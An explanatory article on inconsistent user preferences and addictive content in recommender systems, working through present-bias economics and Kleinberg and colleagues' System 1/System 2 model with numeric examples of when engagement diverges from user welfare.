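# Short-sighted and far-sighted users of recommender systems: inconsistent preferences and addictive content

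## What does it mean for a user's preferences to be inconsistent?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each person, and in what order, from a collection too large to browse. Video apps, social networks, music services and online shops all use one. The software relies mainly on records of behaviour, such as what the person clicked, how long each item stayed on the screen, and how long the session lasted. This observed use is usually called engagement, and many platforms rank their content to increase it.

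Ranking by engagement makes sense if people's choices show what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that most of the models platforms use to infer users' tastes from their behaviour rely on this assumption. It is often harmless. For example, the most viewed calculus tutorial may well be the best one. But clickbait also attracts views, even though its readers may get very little from it.

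Kleinberg and colleagues use a party to illustrate the problem. A guest eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl without giving it much thought. The host sees the nearly empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves crisps, and refills it. The guest eats those too, and goes home wishing there had been fewer. The refill may have been reasonable, since some guests do want more. But a guest can also keep reaching into the bowl while hoping that someone will move it, and a host who watches only the bowl cannot tell these guests apart. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been less risky, because guests are less likely to regret eating salad.

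The economist Richard Thaler hosted a real version of this party as a graduate student, and described it in a lecture that Chicago Booth published. He put out cashews before dinner, and after his guests had eaten half the bowl, he hid the rest in the pantry. The guests, who were economists, thanked him and then wondered why they were grateful, because standard theory holds that an extra option cannot hurt anyone who is free to decline it.

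### Impatience and reversal

One possible answer is that people are impatient: the pleasure of eating comes now and the discomfort later. Impatience alone does not explain the thanks, however. Economists usually represent it with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of an experience once for every day of delay. Seen from today, a stream of daily benefits u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on is worth

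u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …

A person with a low δ cares little about next week. But a low δ does not make them change their plans, because the weight they give Wednesday relative to Tuesday is δ on both Monday and Tuesday.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) proved that people who discount future pleasures according to how far off they are will stick to their own best plans only if they discount at a constant rate. Under any other pattern, they will generally choose the plan that is best today and later want to drop it, even if everything turns out exactly as expected.

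The pattern that matters most for feeds is present bias, an extra weight on whatever is happening now. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, give an example. Offer people in February a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April, and virtually everyone will prefer the seven. Offer the same choice on the morning of 1 April, and most will put the work off. The standard formula adds one parameter, β, also between 0 and 1:

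u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

The factor β reduces the weight of all future payoffs by the same proportion. When β is 1, discounting is constant. *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018), a survey of the field, reports that typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1, so people are impatient about the next few moments and fairly patient about everything after that.

For example, suppose that one more hour of video on Tuesday evening gives a user 6 units of enjoyment at the time but takes away 10 units on Wednesday through tiredness and unfinished work. Each user below considers the hour twice, on Monday and again on Tuesday evening.

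| User | Monday, a day ahead | Tuesday, in the moment | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 | Does not watch, as planned |
| Constant discounting (δ = 0.5) | 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 0.5 | 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 | Watches, as planned |
| Present bias (β = 0.5, δ = 1) | 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 | 6 − 0.5 × 10 = 1 | Watches, against the plan |

The user with constant discounting is short-sighted, and perhaps unwise, but consistent, because Monday's sum is Tuesday's sum multiplied by δ and so always has the same sign. For the present-biased user, both the pleasure and the cost are in the future on Monday, so β reduces them by the same proportion and the cost remains larger. On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate, so β reduces only the cost. The plan reverses only if β is below 0.6, the ratio of the pleasure to the cost. With a milder bias, such as β at 0.7, the evening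 sum is 6 − 7, and the user switches off as planned.

The last two users look identical on Tuesday evening. Both value the hour at 1 and watch, so the platform records sixty minutes from each. They differ only in whether they think on Monday that the hour is a good idea, which the viewing log doesn't record.

### Foreseeing the lapse

How a present-biased user behaves today depends on whether she foresees that her preferences will change. Behavioural economists call people sophisticated if they correctly predict their later preferences, and naive if they expect to keep wanting what they want now. (In the literature on games between users and algorithms, "naive" instead describes a user who ignores how today's clicks affect tomorrow's recommendations.) David Laibson, an economist who did much to establish the formula above, told Harvard Magazine that we plan to cut back on sweets tomorrow,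 but when we are offered chocolate cake the next day, we allow ourselves "just this one piece". Most people probably fall between fully sophisticated and fully naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the existence of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of sophistication, and smokers who keep predicting that they will have willpower tomorrow as evidence of naivety.

A sophisticated user has a reason to act in advance. On Monday she values Tuesday evening's hour on the app at −2, so she would pay or put up with some nuisance to block it. Strotz called this precommitment. A naive user will not bother, because she expects to refuse the hour anyway. The consistent but impatient user will not bother either, because he wants the hour. Low demand for app blockers is therefore weak evidence that people are content with how much they watch. Ericson and Laibson list as open questions why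 pure commitment devices are so rare in markets and why people will usually pay so little for them.

Using a blocker also does not prove that a person's plans reverse. O'Donoghue and Rabin wrote that no time-consistent preferences could explain such devices, but Ericson and Laibson describe a later family of models that does explain them. In these models, resisting a temptation is itself unpleasant, so someone with stable plans may prefer a house without biscuits to avoid the effort of resisting them, even if she would have left them alone.

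O'Donoghue and Rabin studied an activity that a person must do exactly once. Sophistication protects people from endless delay when the unpleasant part comes first, as in writing a paper, but it can leave them worse off when the reward comes first. Suppose a person has a voucher for one film, to be used within four weeks. The films are worth 4, 7, 12 and 20 in successive weeks, and β is one half. In week three, 12 now is worth more than half of 20, so anyone with this bias who has waited that long will go then. A naive person waits through the first two weeks, expecting to hold out for the 20, and ends up with 12. A sophisticated person knows that she would give in in week three, so in week two she would compare 7 now with half of 12 and take the 7. She foresees this too, so in week one she compares 4 with half of 7 and goes at once. She ends up with 4, which is 8 less than the naive person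 gets.

O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that many of their detailed results are specific to one-off activities, and using a feed is not one. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that people will overcome a weakness once they are told about it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users have full foresight, so the reflective part of the user allows for the impulsive part's behaviour before deciding whether to open the app. These users can still overconsume, even though they predict their own behaviour correctly.

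### The divided self

Present bias puts a person's present self in conflict with their future selves. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) models a consumer as a sequence of selves playing a game, in which each self controls one period and anticipates what later selves will do. In Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's earlier model (1981), two selves exist at the same time, a far-sighted planner and a doer who cares only about present pleasure. *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Thaler's Nobel prize, describes two ways for the planner to restrain the doer. One is to impose rules that narrow the doer's choices. The other is willpower, which Thaler compares to guilt that reduces the pleasure of each bite.

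*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) made this kind of model more precise. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves. They all enjoy the same things in the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future. Before each choice, the long-run self can make an effort to change what the current short-run self wants. This takes a lot of effort when a pleasure is at hand, and almost none when the decision concerns next week, because the current short-run self has no stake in next week. The model gives another explanation of why restraint is easy on Monday and hard on Tuesday, without using β.

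Kleinberg and colleagues' model of feeds belongs to this second family. System 1 is the impulsive part of the user and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is the reflective part and weighs the session as a whole. The names come from psychology, where they stand for fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, but Kleinberg and colleagues say their model does not rely on those associations.

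"Inconsistent" has a slightly wider meaning in a model with simultaneous selves than it had for Strotz. Ericson and Laibson find it unclear whether such models count as inconsistent in the strict sense, because the planner keeps to its plans once they account for the disutility of restraint. But what a person does in the moment still conflicts with what they want on reflection. That conflict is enough to undermine revealed preference, whether it is between the user at different times or between two parts of the user at the same time.

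Which side represents the user's real preferences is a separate question. Kleinberg and colleagues treat System 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that such comparisons are "in principle problematic" because the selves disagree, but adopt the long-run view as the natural one in most situations. Ericson and Laibson prefer "present-focused" to "present-biased" to avoid prejudging the behaviour as a mistake. The long-run view still counts pleasure, which makes it easier to defend. On Monday, the user weighs all 6 units of enjoyment against the 10 units she would lose, but does not give the enjoyment double weight for being close. The long-run view's weakness is that someone planning on Monday may misjudge how badly she will need an hour's rest on Tuesday.

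### Habit, and what "addictive" means

In habit formation, past consumption of a good changes how appealing it is now. This doesn't happen in the video example, where Tuesday's hour of watching has no effect on the appeal of Wednesday's. Habit formation can occur in people with no inner conflict. The best-known model of it is in Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In the model, what a person gets from a good today depends on today's consumption and on a stock of past consumption, which grows with each use and shrinks over time. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. Their examples include alcohol, cocaine and cigarettes, but also work, music, religion and television.

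In Becker and Murphy's model, addicts are rational in the sense that they follow one consistent plan to maximise lifetime utility. When the good is harmful, a larger stock of past consumption lowers future well-being, and addicts take that into account with every dose. Heavy discounting of the future makes harmful addictions more likely, but they can occur without it. If the habit is strong enough, the model has a tipping point: a person slightly above it consumes more and more, while a person slightly below it gradually stops. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why people quit strong addictions abruptly, or "cold turkey".

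The choice between this account and present bias matters for policy. If addicts are following their own consistent plans, a government has grounds to intervene only for the harm they do to others. *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a study of cigarette taxes, found the earlier evidence for the rational model very fragile, but its own test was more favourable. Smoking fell after states had enacted a tax rise but before the rise took effect, which suggests that smokers look ahead. This does not show that their preferences are consistent, because a sophisticated smoker with present bias also looks ahead and would still like to be stopped from smoking.

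A real viewer may be impatient, inconsistent and habituated all at once, but the basic model in Kleinberg and colleagues isolates the inconsistency. It does not track past viewing, so one evening's session does not make the next evening's more tempting. "Addictive content" here means content whose pull on System 1 keeps a person going whether or not System 2 wants to continue. The term is not a diagnosis or a legal category. Such content is not always bad for the viewer, who may be enjoying a film that System 2 would have chosen anyway. The pull also varies from person to person, as it does with food. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some people have trouble resisting nuts and others do not.

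## How does the model of an impulsive and a reflective system work?

In Kleinberg and colleagues' basic model, a user goes through a feed of posts, tweets or videos one item at a time. The platform sets the order, so the user's only choice is whether to carry on or leave. Each item may or may not appeal to System 1, and it may or may not benefit System 2. Four quantities determine what happens:

- Moreishness, p, is the probability that an item makes System 1 carry on to the next one.
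- Span, q, is the probability, after each item, that System 2 still wants more. With probability 1 − q, System 2 is done, and nothing further in that session will benefit it.
- Value, v, is the average benefit System 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- The outside option, W, is what the same time would be worth to System 2 elsewhere, for example asleep or with friends.

One sentence of the paper gives the probability of being done as q. This is a slip, since the paper's definitions and formulas, and Kleinberg and colleagues' conference slides, all use 1 − q.

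Span, the least intuitive of the four, can be thought of as an appetite whose size the user doesn't know in advance. Each item uses up some of the appetite, and the user notices the limit only when they pass it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a constant q if the size of the appetite follows an exponential distribution. A short clip uses up less appetite than a long one, so a feed of short clips would have a higher q.

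### Who decides, and when

System 2 decides whether to visit the platform. Once the session has started, System 1 reacts first to every item. If the item appeals to System 1, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. System 2 decides whether to stay or leave only when an item does not appeal to System 1.

For example, suppose a woman opens a video app after dinner. Each video she still wants is worth 3 to her, and reading a novel for the same few minutes would be worth 1. The first video appeals to System 1, so she watches a second. The second doesn't, so System 2 takes over, and because it is still interested, she watches a third. After the third video, System 2 has had enough, but the video appealed to System 1, so she watches a fourth, and then a fifth for the same reason. The fifth doesn't appeal to System 1, so System 2 takes over again and she closes the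 app.

She wanted three videos and watched five. Each of the first three was worth 2 more to her than reading, and each of the last two was worth 1 less, so the session left her 4 better off than if she had never opened the app. If she had stopped after the third video, she would have been 6 better off than if she had never opened it.

### Deriving the two formulas

A user without a System 1 is the simplest case. She visits if v is at least W, and she leaves as soon as she is done. She always watches the first item, watches the second with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. The average length of her session is therefore

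1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q)

If q is 0.5, she watches two items on average. Each is worth v − W more than the alternative, so her expected utility is (v − W)/(1 − q). When q rises, her sessions get longer and her utility rises, so a platform could reasonably take longer sessions as a sign of happier users.

Adding System 1 does not change this part of the session, because both systems want to carry on, so it doesn't matter which is in control. It also doesn't matter whether the items that appeal to System 1 tend to be better or worse for System 2, because the user watches them all at this stage.

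This reasoning requires that System 2 always chooses to stay when it is interested and in control. It does, because q is constant. A user who is still interested after ten items has the same prospects as when she opened the app, so if opening it was worthwhile, staying is too.

The difference comes once System 2 is done. The user can leave at once if the last item she wanted did not appeal to System 1. Otherwise she watches another, and keeps going until an item fails to appeal. She watches one unwanted item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which gives an average overrun of

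p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p)

Each of these items brings System 2 nothing and costs it W. Adding the wanted part of the session and the overrun gives the model's two formulas:

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative number, System 2 does not open the app, and both utility and session length are zero.

Rearranging the formulas makes the role of moreishness clearer:

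Expected utility = v/(1 − q) − W × expected session length

The total benefit of the content is v/(1 − q), which does not depend on p. Raising p while v, q and W stay the same therefore makes the session longer without adding any benefit.

### Long sessions and sudden exits

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. The user then wants two items on average, which together are worth 4 more to her than the alternative.

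| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Overrun | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | (2) | (9) | 0, instead of 11 | 0, instead of −5 |

At p = 0.75, the user watches five items on average, of which System 2 wants only two. Visiting is still rational, even though she may regret many sessions, because it leaves her 1 better off on average than staying away. In three-quarters of her sessions she watches past the point where System 2 would have stopped, since the chance of at least one unwanted item is p. If every wanted item is worth exactly 3, about 29% of her sessions leave her worse off than if she had not opened the app.

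As p rises further, utility falls smoothly to zero but session length keeps growing. The user stops visiting just past p = 0.8. The content gives her a total benefit of 6 and each item takes time she values at 1, so the longest average session she will accept is six items. A platform that steadily made its content more moreish would therefore see sessions lengthen until the user left. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey". They mention as a familiar observation, not a measured fact, that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often the platform's heaviest users.

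A user with no System 1 would also leave all at once if the value of the content fell below W, so an abrupt exit alone is not evidence of inner conflict. But a rise in moreishness lengthens her sessions right up to the exit, whereas a fall in value does not.

A change in the user's life can have the same effect. At p = 0.75 her utility is 6 − 5W, so she quits if her outside option W rises above 1.2, as it might for a student before an exam. If p were zero, her utility would be 6 − 2W, and she would not quit until the outside option had tripled to 3. The outside option matters more when the overrun is longer, because she gives up more time each time she opens the app.

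This explanation of cold turkey differs from Becker and Murphy's, which relies on habit. The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model stays away because tonight's session is not worth having, and she would return without relapse or struggle if p fell back below 0.8.

In the model, a user might avoid a platform either because its content is worth less than the outside option, or because the content is good but she expects to be unable to stop. At p = 0.9, for example, she stays away even though each wanted item is still worth three times the outside option.

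A user can stay away from a platform only if System 2 gets to make that decision. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people also come across a platform's content when friends share it in other apps, and that System 2 then has no chance to refuse. At p = 0.9, a user who starts watching this way will leave at the first opportunity, even if she is still enjoying herself, because staying would leave her worse off. But that opportunity comes after ten items on average, and by then she is already about 4.5 worse off.

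### Which part of the user is short-sighted?

System 1 is short-sighted in that it gives the future no weight at all, whereas an impatient person gives it a low weight. Neither the length of the session so far nor anything still to come affects System 1.

When an item appeals to System 1, the user continues to the next item. System 2 can only refuse to open the app, or leave when an item doesn't appeal to System 1. It has no willpower to override System 1, unlike the long-run self in Fudenberg and Levine's model.

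System 2, the part of the user that plans, gives every item in the session the same weight. The formulas contain neither β nor δ, and the user loses the outside option at the same moment as she watches the item. The model therefore produces overuse without any present bias in System 2. The user's preferences are inconsistent because System 1 can continue a session that System 2 wants to end.

Kleinberg and colleagues call System 2 "sophisticated" and System 1 "naive", terms they take from O'Donoghue and Rabin. The word "naive" fits System 1 only loosely, because System 1 has no beliefs about the future that could be wrong.

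Much depends on System 2's sophistication, because before opening the app it has to forecast the overrun as well as the part of the session it wants. If System 2 ignored System 1 and expected to leave as soon as it was done, it would expect a utility of 4 whatever the value of p, and would always open the app. At p = 0.9, the user would watch eleven items and end up 5 worse off in an average session, but would never go cold turkey. Underestimating System 1 can have the same effect. A user who believed p was 0.75 when it was really 0.9 would expect to gain 1 from each visit but would lose 5 on average.

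The forecast therefore causes the sudden exit. It also ensures that nobody in the model keeps using a platform that leaves them worse off on average than staying away, though moreishness can still take away most of the benefit users could have had. Because the model rules out persistent losses from visiting by assuming foresight, it cannot show that such losses don't happen.

Kleinberg and colleagues make the assumption less demanding by noting that users need not know p, q and v separately, as long as they can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them overall. Someone who has used an app for months may be able to do this without thinking about probabilities. This is less plausible for a new user or anyone whose feed has recently changed.

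### When interest fades steadily

In the basic model, each item is worth v on average to System 2 until its interest suddenly ends, and nothing afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which interest fades at a constant rate, so that each item is worth a fixed fraction g of the one before. Counting from zero, item t is worth v × gᵗ on average.

Suppose that System 2 has control just before item t. If it chooses to go on, it accepts that item and however many more System 1 adds before System 2 next has control. This run of items has an average length of 1/(1 − p), so its expected cost is W/(1 − p). Its expected benefit is

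vgᵗ × (1 + pg + p²g² + …) = vgᵗ/(1 − pg)

System 2 goes on if the benefit is at least as large as the cost, which means that

vgᵗ/W ≥ (1 − pg)/(1 − p)

It can judge each run separately because later items are always worth less, so if one run is not worth starting, no later run will be.

The left-hand side shrinks as the session continues, so there is a last item, t\*, that System 2 would choose to watch. After that item, System 2 leaves as soon as it has control. If t\* is zero or more, the expected session length is t\* + 1/(1 − p). If even the item at t = 0 fails the test, the user does not visit.

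In the table below, v is still 3 and W is still 1, but g is 0.8, so each item is worth a fifth less than the one before.

| Moreishness (p) | System 2 is ready to leave after | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 5 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 items | 6 | 4.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 items | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 item | 10 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | does not visit | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.75, System 2 is ready to leave after three items, although the fourth would be worth about 1.5 on average, which is more than the outside option. The user may be unable to stop after the fourth item, and the longer run that could follow isn't worth watching. She may therefore close the app while she is still interested, which never happens in the basic model once she has decided to visit.

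Kleinberg and colleagues prove that raising p can make System 2 unwilling to continue at a given point, but never more willing. Session length therefore no longer rises steadily with moreishness, but drops by one item each time t\* falls by one, then grows again. In the example, the first drop comes at p ≈ 0.53. Utility does not jump, because at each drop System 2 is indifferent between staying and leaving.

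The user still quits cold turkey without the assumption that interest ends all at once. Just before p reaches 0.91, the average session lasts almost eleven items and its utility is close to zero. Above that point, the user stays away.

### What the model leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues prove results about p, q, v and W but do not estimate these quantities from data, so the numbers in the examples are illustrative. Their model also leaves out several things that probably matter to real users.

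The model leaves out habit formation, which Kleinberg and colleagues accept may play a major role in overconsumption but leave to future work. If each session made the next one slightly more moreish, a user could drift from p = 0.5 to the point of quitting even if the platform's content stayed the same.

The user also learns nothing during a session, because she already knows the average value of the content and each item is an independent draw. A real person might conclude after three dull videos that the feed is poor tonight and leave, but in the model those videos don't change what the user expects from the next one. The hundredth item is as likely to appeal to System 1 as the first.

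In the basic model, users cannot choose between items. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' work to model that choice. Each item has two scores, one for enrichment (its inherent value to the user) and one for temptation (its immediate appeal). The user picks the item with the highest weighted sum of the two. Suppose a documentary scores 8 for enrichment and 2 for temptation, and a thriller scores 3 and 9. A user who gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6 will watch the thriller, because its weighted sum is 6.6 and the documentary's is 4.4.

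In Anwar and colleagues' model, activities away from the platform can be tempting too. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a fifteen-hour flight, with little else to do. The outside option in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is simpler. It has value for System 2 but does not tempt System 1, so it does not describe a phone game or a rival app well. Anwar and colleagues consider their model better suited to services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, than to feeds such as Instagram, where seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it. Kleinberg and colleagues' basic model, in which the next item arrives without being chosen, is closer to a feed.

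Finally, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the content does not respond to the user, so p, q and v stay the same throughout a session whatever she does. This is more plausible when sessions are short compared with the supply of suitable content. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, drops this assumption. System 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and System 1 determines how long the engagement lasts. Shirali treats the run of content the user watches between one System 2 decision and the next as a single item. If each run has a constant chance of ending at every step, the user behaves as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. At p = 0.75, a run would last four steps on average. In the basic model, System 2 can refuse only by staying away or leaving, which does not affect later content. In Shirali's model, the user can turn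 down one recommendation and stay in the session, and the algorithm uses the refusal to choose what to show next.

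## When does more engagement leave users worse off?

The examples so far treated moreishness, span and value as fixed, but a platform influences all three through the content it shows. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations of p, q and v that the available content allows the "content manifold". Each possible feed is a point in this set, and changing the feed moves the platform to another point.

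The platform does not know which point it is at. It can observe features of its content, such as topic and format, and how long people stay, but not p, q, v or utility. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it wants only to make its users better off. Because it cannot measure that directly, it treats longer sessions as a sign of success. It tries a change on some users and keeps it if their sessions are longer than other users' sessions.

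### Quality or moreishness?

Suppose the platform starts from the earlier example without moreishness (W = 1, p = 0, q = 0.5 and v = 3), where the average session lasts two items and is worth 4 to the user. On one possible manifold, content differs only in quality, and the platform can raise q and v by equal amounts while p stays at zero. On another, content differs only in moreishness, and the platform can raise p while q and v stay fixed. The table compares the user's utility on the two manifolds at the same average session length.

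| Average session | Utility if quality rose | Utility if moreishness rose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 items | 4 | 4 |
| 3 items | 6.5 | 3 |
| 5 items | 11.5 | 1 |
| 6 items | 14 | 0 |

When a platform's average session lengthens from two items to three, its users may be better off by 2.5 or worse off by 1, and the average doesn't show which. The averages in the two cases differ only after six items, when making the content any more moreish makes the user quit, while improving its quality further makes her stay even longer.

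More detailed records of session length don't always show whether quality or moreishness rose. In the three-item row, the two cases have the same average but different distributions. One-item sessions are the most common if quality rose, whereas one-item and two-item sessions are equally common if moreishness rose. An analyst who was sure the model was right could use that difference to tell the cases apart, but it can disappear once p and q are both above zero. Every session consists of one item, then any further items System 2 wants, then the overrun. The number of further wanted items depends on q in the same way the overrun depends on p, so swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. When v is 3, a feed with q at 0.75 and p at 0.5 gives the user a utility of 7, but swapping those values reduces it to 1. Sessions average five items on both feeds, and no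 record of session lengths, however long, could distinguish them.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility, because sessions lengthen up to the point where she quits. This assumes sufficiently moreish content exists. If the most moreish content available had p = 0.6, the platform would choose it, and the user would have sessions of 3.5 items and a utility of 2.5.

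### When value and moreishness rise together

Content that is hard to turn off is often more enjoyable too. A funnier video, for example, may appeal to both systems. To represent this, keep W at 1 and q at 0.5, and let a single number z, between 0 and 1, raise both moreishness and value, so that p = z and v = 2 + 2z. The formulas for utility and session length become

Expected utility = 2 + 4z − z/(1 − z)

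Expected session length = 2 + z/(1 − z)

| z | Value per wanted item | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.84 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 3.7 | 0 (does not visit) | 0 |

Engagement and utility rise together until z = 0.5, after which engagement keeps rising but utility falls. At z = 0.75, the user's utility is back to its starting level, though her average session is two and a half times as long. Engagement peaks at z ≈ 0.84, just before she quits.

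As z increases, utility rises until z = 0.5 and then falls, because the overrun starts to grow faster than the benefit. The user wants two items on average, and each gains 2 in value per unit of z, so the benefit grows at a constant rate of 4. The overrun grows at a rate of 1/(1 − z)², which is 1 at z = 0, 4 at z = 0.5 and about 40 at z = 0.84.

A platform on this manifold would gather misleading evidence. If it checked its early changes against a careful survey, it would find that longer sessions went with happier users, and it might then stop running the survey. Cutting moreishness to zero would also be a mistake, because lowering z from 0.5 to 0 would reduce utility from 3 to 2.

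Utility peaks at a z above 0 only if the value v rises by more than W(1 − q) per unit of z, which is 0.5 here. If v rises by less, utility falls from the start, as it does when only moreishness varies.

### Mixing content from different sources

A platform can also move along a manifold by changing its mix of content. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the platform picks each item at random from several sources, the feed's p, q and v are the weighted averages of the sources' values. The user decides whether to continue before she sees the next item, so only the averages affect her decision.

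Suppose a platform has science videos with p = 0 and short clips with p = 0.9, both with q = 0.5 and v = 3. The user would stay away from a feed of only clips. But if half the items were clips, p would be 0.45 and a visit would be worth about 3.2 to her. The platform could raise the share of clips to eight-ninths before she quit, and that mix would maximise engagement. The clips would lengthen her sessions, but she would open the app only because the feed also had science videos. A platform that measured only session length would count replacing most of the science videos with clips as an improvement.

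### Two reasons for the optima to differ

These examples use particular manifolds, but Kleinberg and colleagues also have a result for manifolds of any shape, their Theorem 4.1. It compares the content that maximises utility with the content that maximises engagement. Suppose that the two strictly disagree, so that the first gives strictly more utility and the second strictly longer sessions. Then at least one of the following is true of the engagement-maximising content:

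- It has higher moreishness.
- It has higher span but lower value per item.

The proof starts with the case where the engagement-maximising content is no more moreish than the alternative, so its overrun can't be longer. Its sessions are still longer, so the wanted part must be longer, which means q is higher. More wanted items with no extra overrun would make the user better off unless each item was worth less, so v must be lower.

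A long series of tutorials has higher span and lower value than a single short one that could replace it. Suppose a man wants to fix a dripping tap, System 1 plays no part (p = 0), and W is 1. One good video is worth 6 to him and is all he needs, so he watches one item and his utility is 5. A series that spreads the same instructions over five videos on average is worth 1.2 per video, so he watches five and his utility is 1. If the platform shows only the series, he will still watch it, because 1 is better than nothing, and the platform will record five times as much engagement.

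Engagement can mislead even when users' preferences are consistent. A user without System 1 never loses control and, given what is on offer, never watches a video he would rather have skipped. But longer sessions are a sign that he is happier only if the extra length doesn't come with a loss of value.

The theorem gives conditions that must hold when the optima differ, but it doesn't establish that the optima differ whenever those conditions hold. Making content more moreish doesn't always leave the user worse off, as the rise from z = 0 to z = 0.5 showed.

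### When engagement is a good proxy

Ruling out both problems makes engagement a reasonable guide. In Theorem 4.2, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that no content has moreishness above some limit a, and that the value of all content lies within b of some typical value v₀. Let L be the average session length with the content that is best for the user. Then maximising engagement costs her at most

2bL + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

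compared with the best utility she could have had.

The first term covers differences in value. The best content may be worth b more than v₀ per item and the chosen content b less, so she can lose up to 2b on each item. The possible loss grows with the length of the session. The second term covers moreishness. The overrun averages at most a/(1 − a) items. Each of those items may have replaced one she wanted, so the formula multiplies the overrun by the value of a wanted item, not just by W.

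For example, suppose v₀ is 3, b is 0.1, and the best content gives five-item sessions with a utility of 10. The user loses at most about 1.3 if a is 0.1, and at most 4.1 if a is 0.5. If a is 0.8, the limit on the loss is 13.4, which is more than the entire utility of 10, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. On the manifold where only quality varied, value could differ a lot between items, but engagement was still a perfect guide because v and q rose together. A platform with content ranging from clickbait to lectures is unlikely to meet the condition of nearly equal value, but it might come closer within a narrow category, such as full-length concerts.

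### How many options should a menu have?

Some services ask users to choose the next item from a list, as YouTube does when autoplay is off. A longer list gives System 2 better options, but it also contains more thumbnails and titles, any of which may tempt System 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to cover menus. Having to choose interrupts System 1, so the last item's appeal no longer keeps the user on the platform. She scans the new options in random order and immediately takes the first one that appeals to System 1. If none does, she uses System 2 to pick the most valuable option or leave. When each option has a probability p of appealing to System 1, the probability that at least one of d options does is 1 − (1 − p)ᵈ.

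Suppose that each option is worth 1 or 4 with equal probability, as in one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, and that p is 0.1, q is 0.5 and W is 1. Their formulas then give these results:

| Options | Chance of catching System 1 | Average value of best option | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 41% | 3.9 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
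| 14 | 77% | 4.0 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 79% | 4.0 | 0 (does not visit) | 0 |

A menu of three options is best for the user, while a menu of fourteen maximises engagement. As the menu grows, its best option is soon worth almost 4, so adding more options hardly helps System 2, but the chance that an option attracts System 1 keeps rising. System 1's choices are worth only 2.5 on average, however long the menu is.

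The menu that maximises engagement can be shorter than the best menu for the user, as well as longer. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example where it is shorter. In it, the user wants exactly one item (q = 0), each option is worth either 1.011 or 1.05, the outside option is worth 1, and p is 0.01.

With one option, an item must be worth about 1.010 for her to choose it, given the small risk of an overrun. Even the less valuable item just meets that threshold, so she always watches. With two options, the risk of an overrun is higher and the threshold rises to about 1.020. She now accepts only an item worth 1.05, and leaves at once if neither option is that good. Her average session falls from 1.01 items to 0.77, but her utility rises from 0.0204 to 0.0220 because she more often finds the better item. The differences are tiny, so the example proves that the reversal is possible but is not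 evidence that it is common. In most of the combinations of p and q that Kleinberg and colleagues plot, the menu that maximises engagement is at least as long as the one that is best for the user.

The menu model also assumes that today's choice doesn't affect the next menu. On a real service, clicking on celebrity news tends to bring up more of it.

### Adding a profit motive

A platform funded by advertising would choose the same content as the well-meaning platform, because advertisers pay for users' time. The two would behave differently only if they learned what sessions were worth to users. In the earlier example, the well-meaning platform would then move from z = 0.84 back to z = 0.5, but the advertising platform would lose about 60% of its viewing time by doing so. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) reports that advertising brought in about 97% of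 Meta's revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore show that good intentions are not enough to protect users, but they do not show that profit is unimportant.

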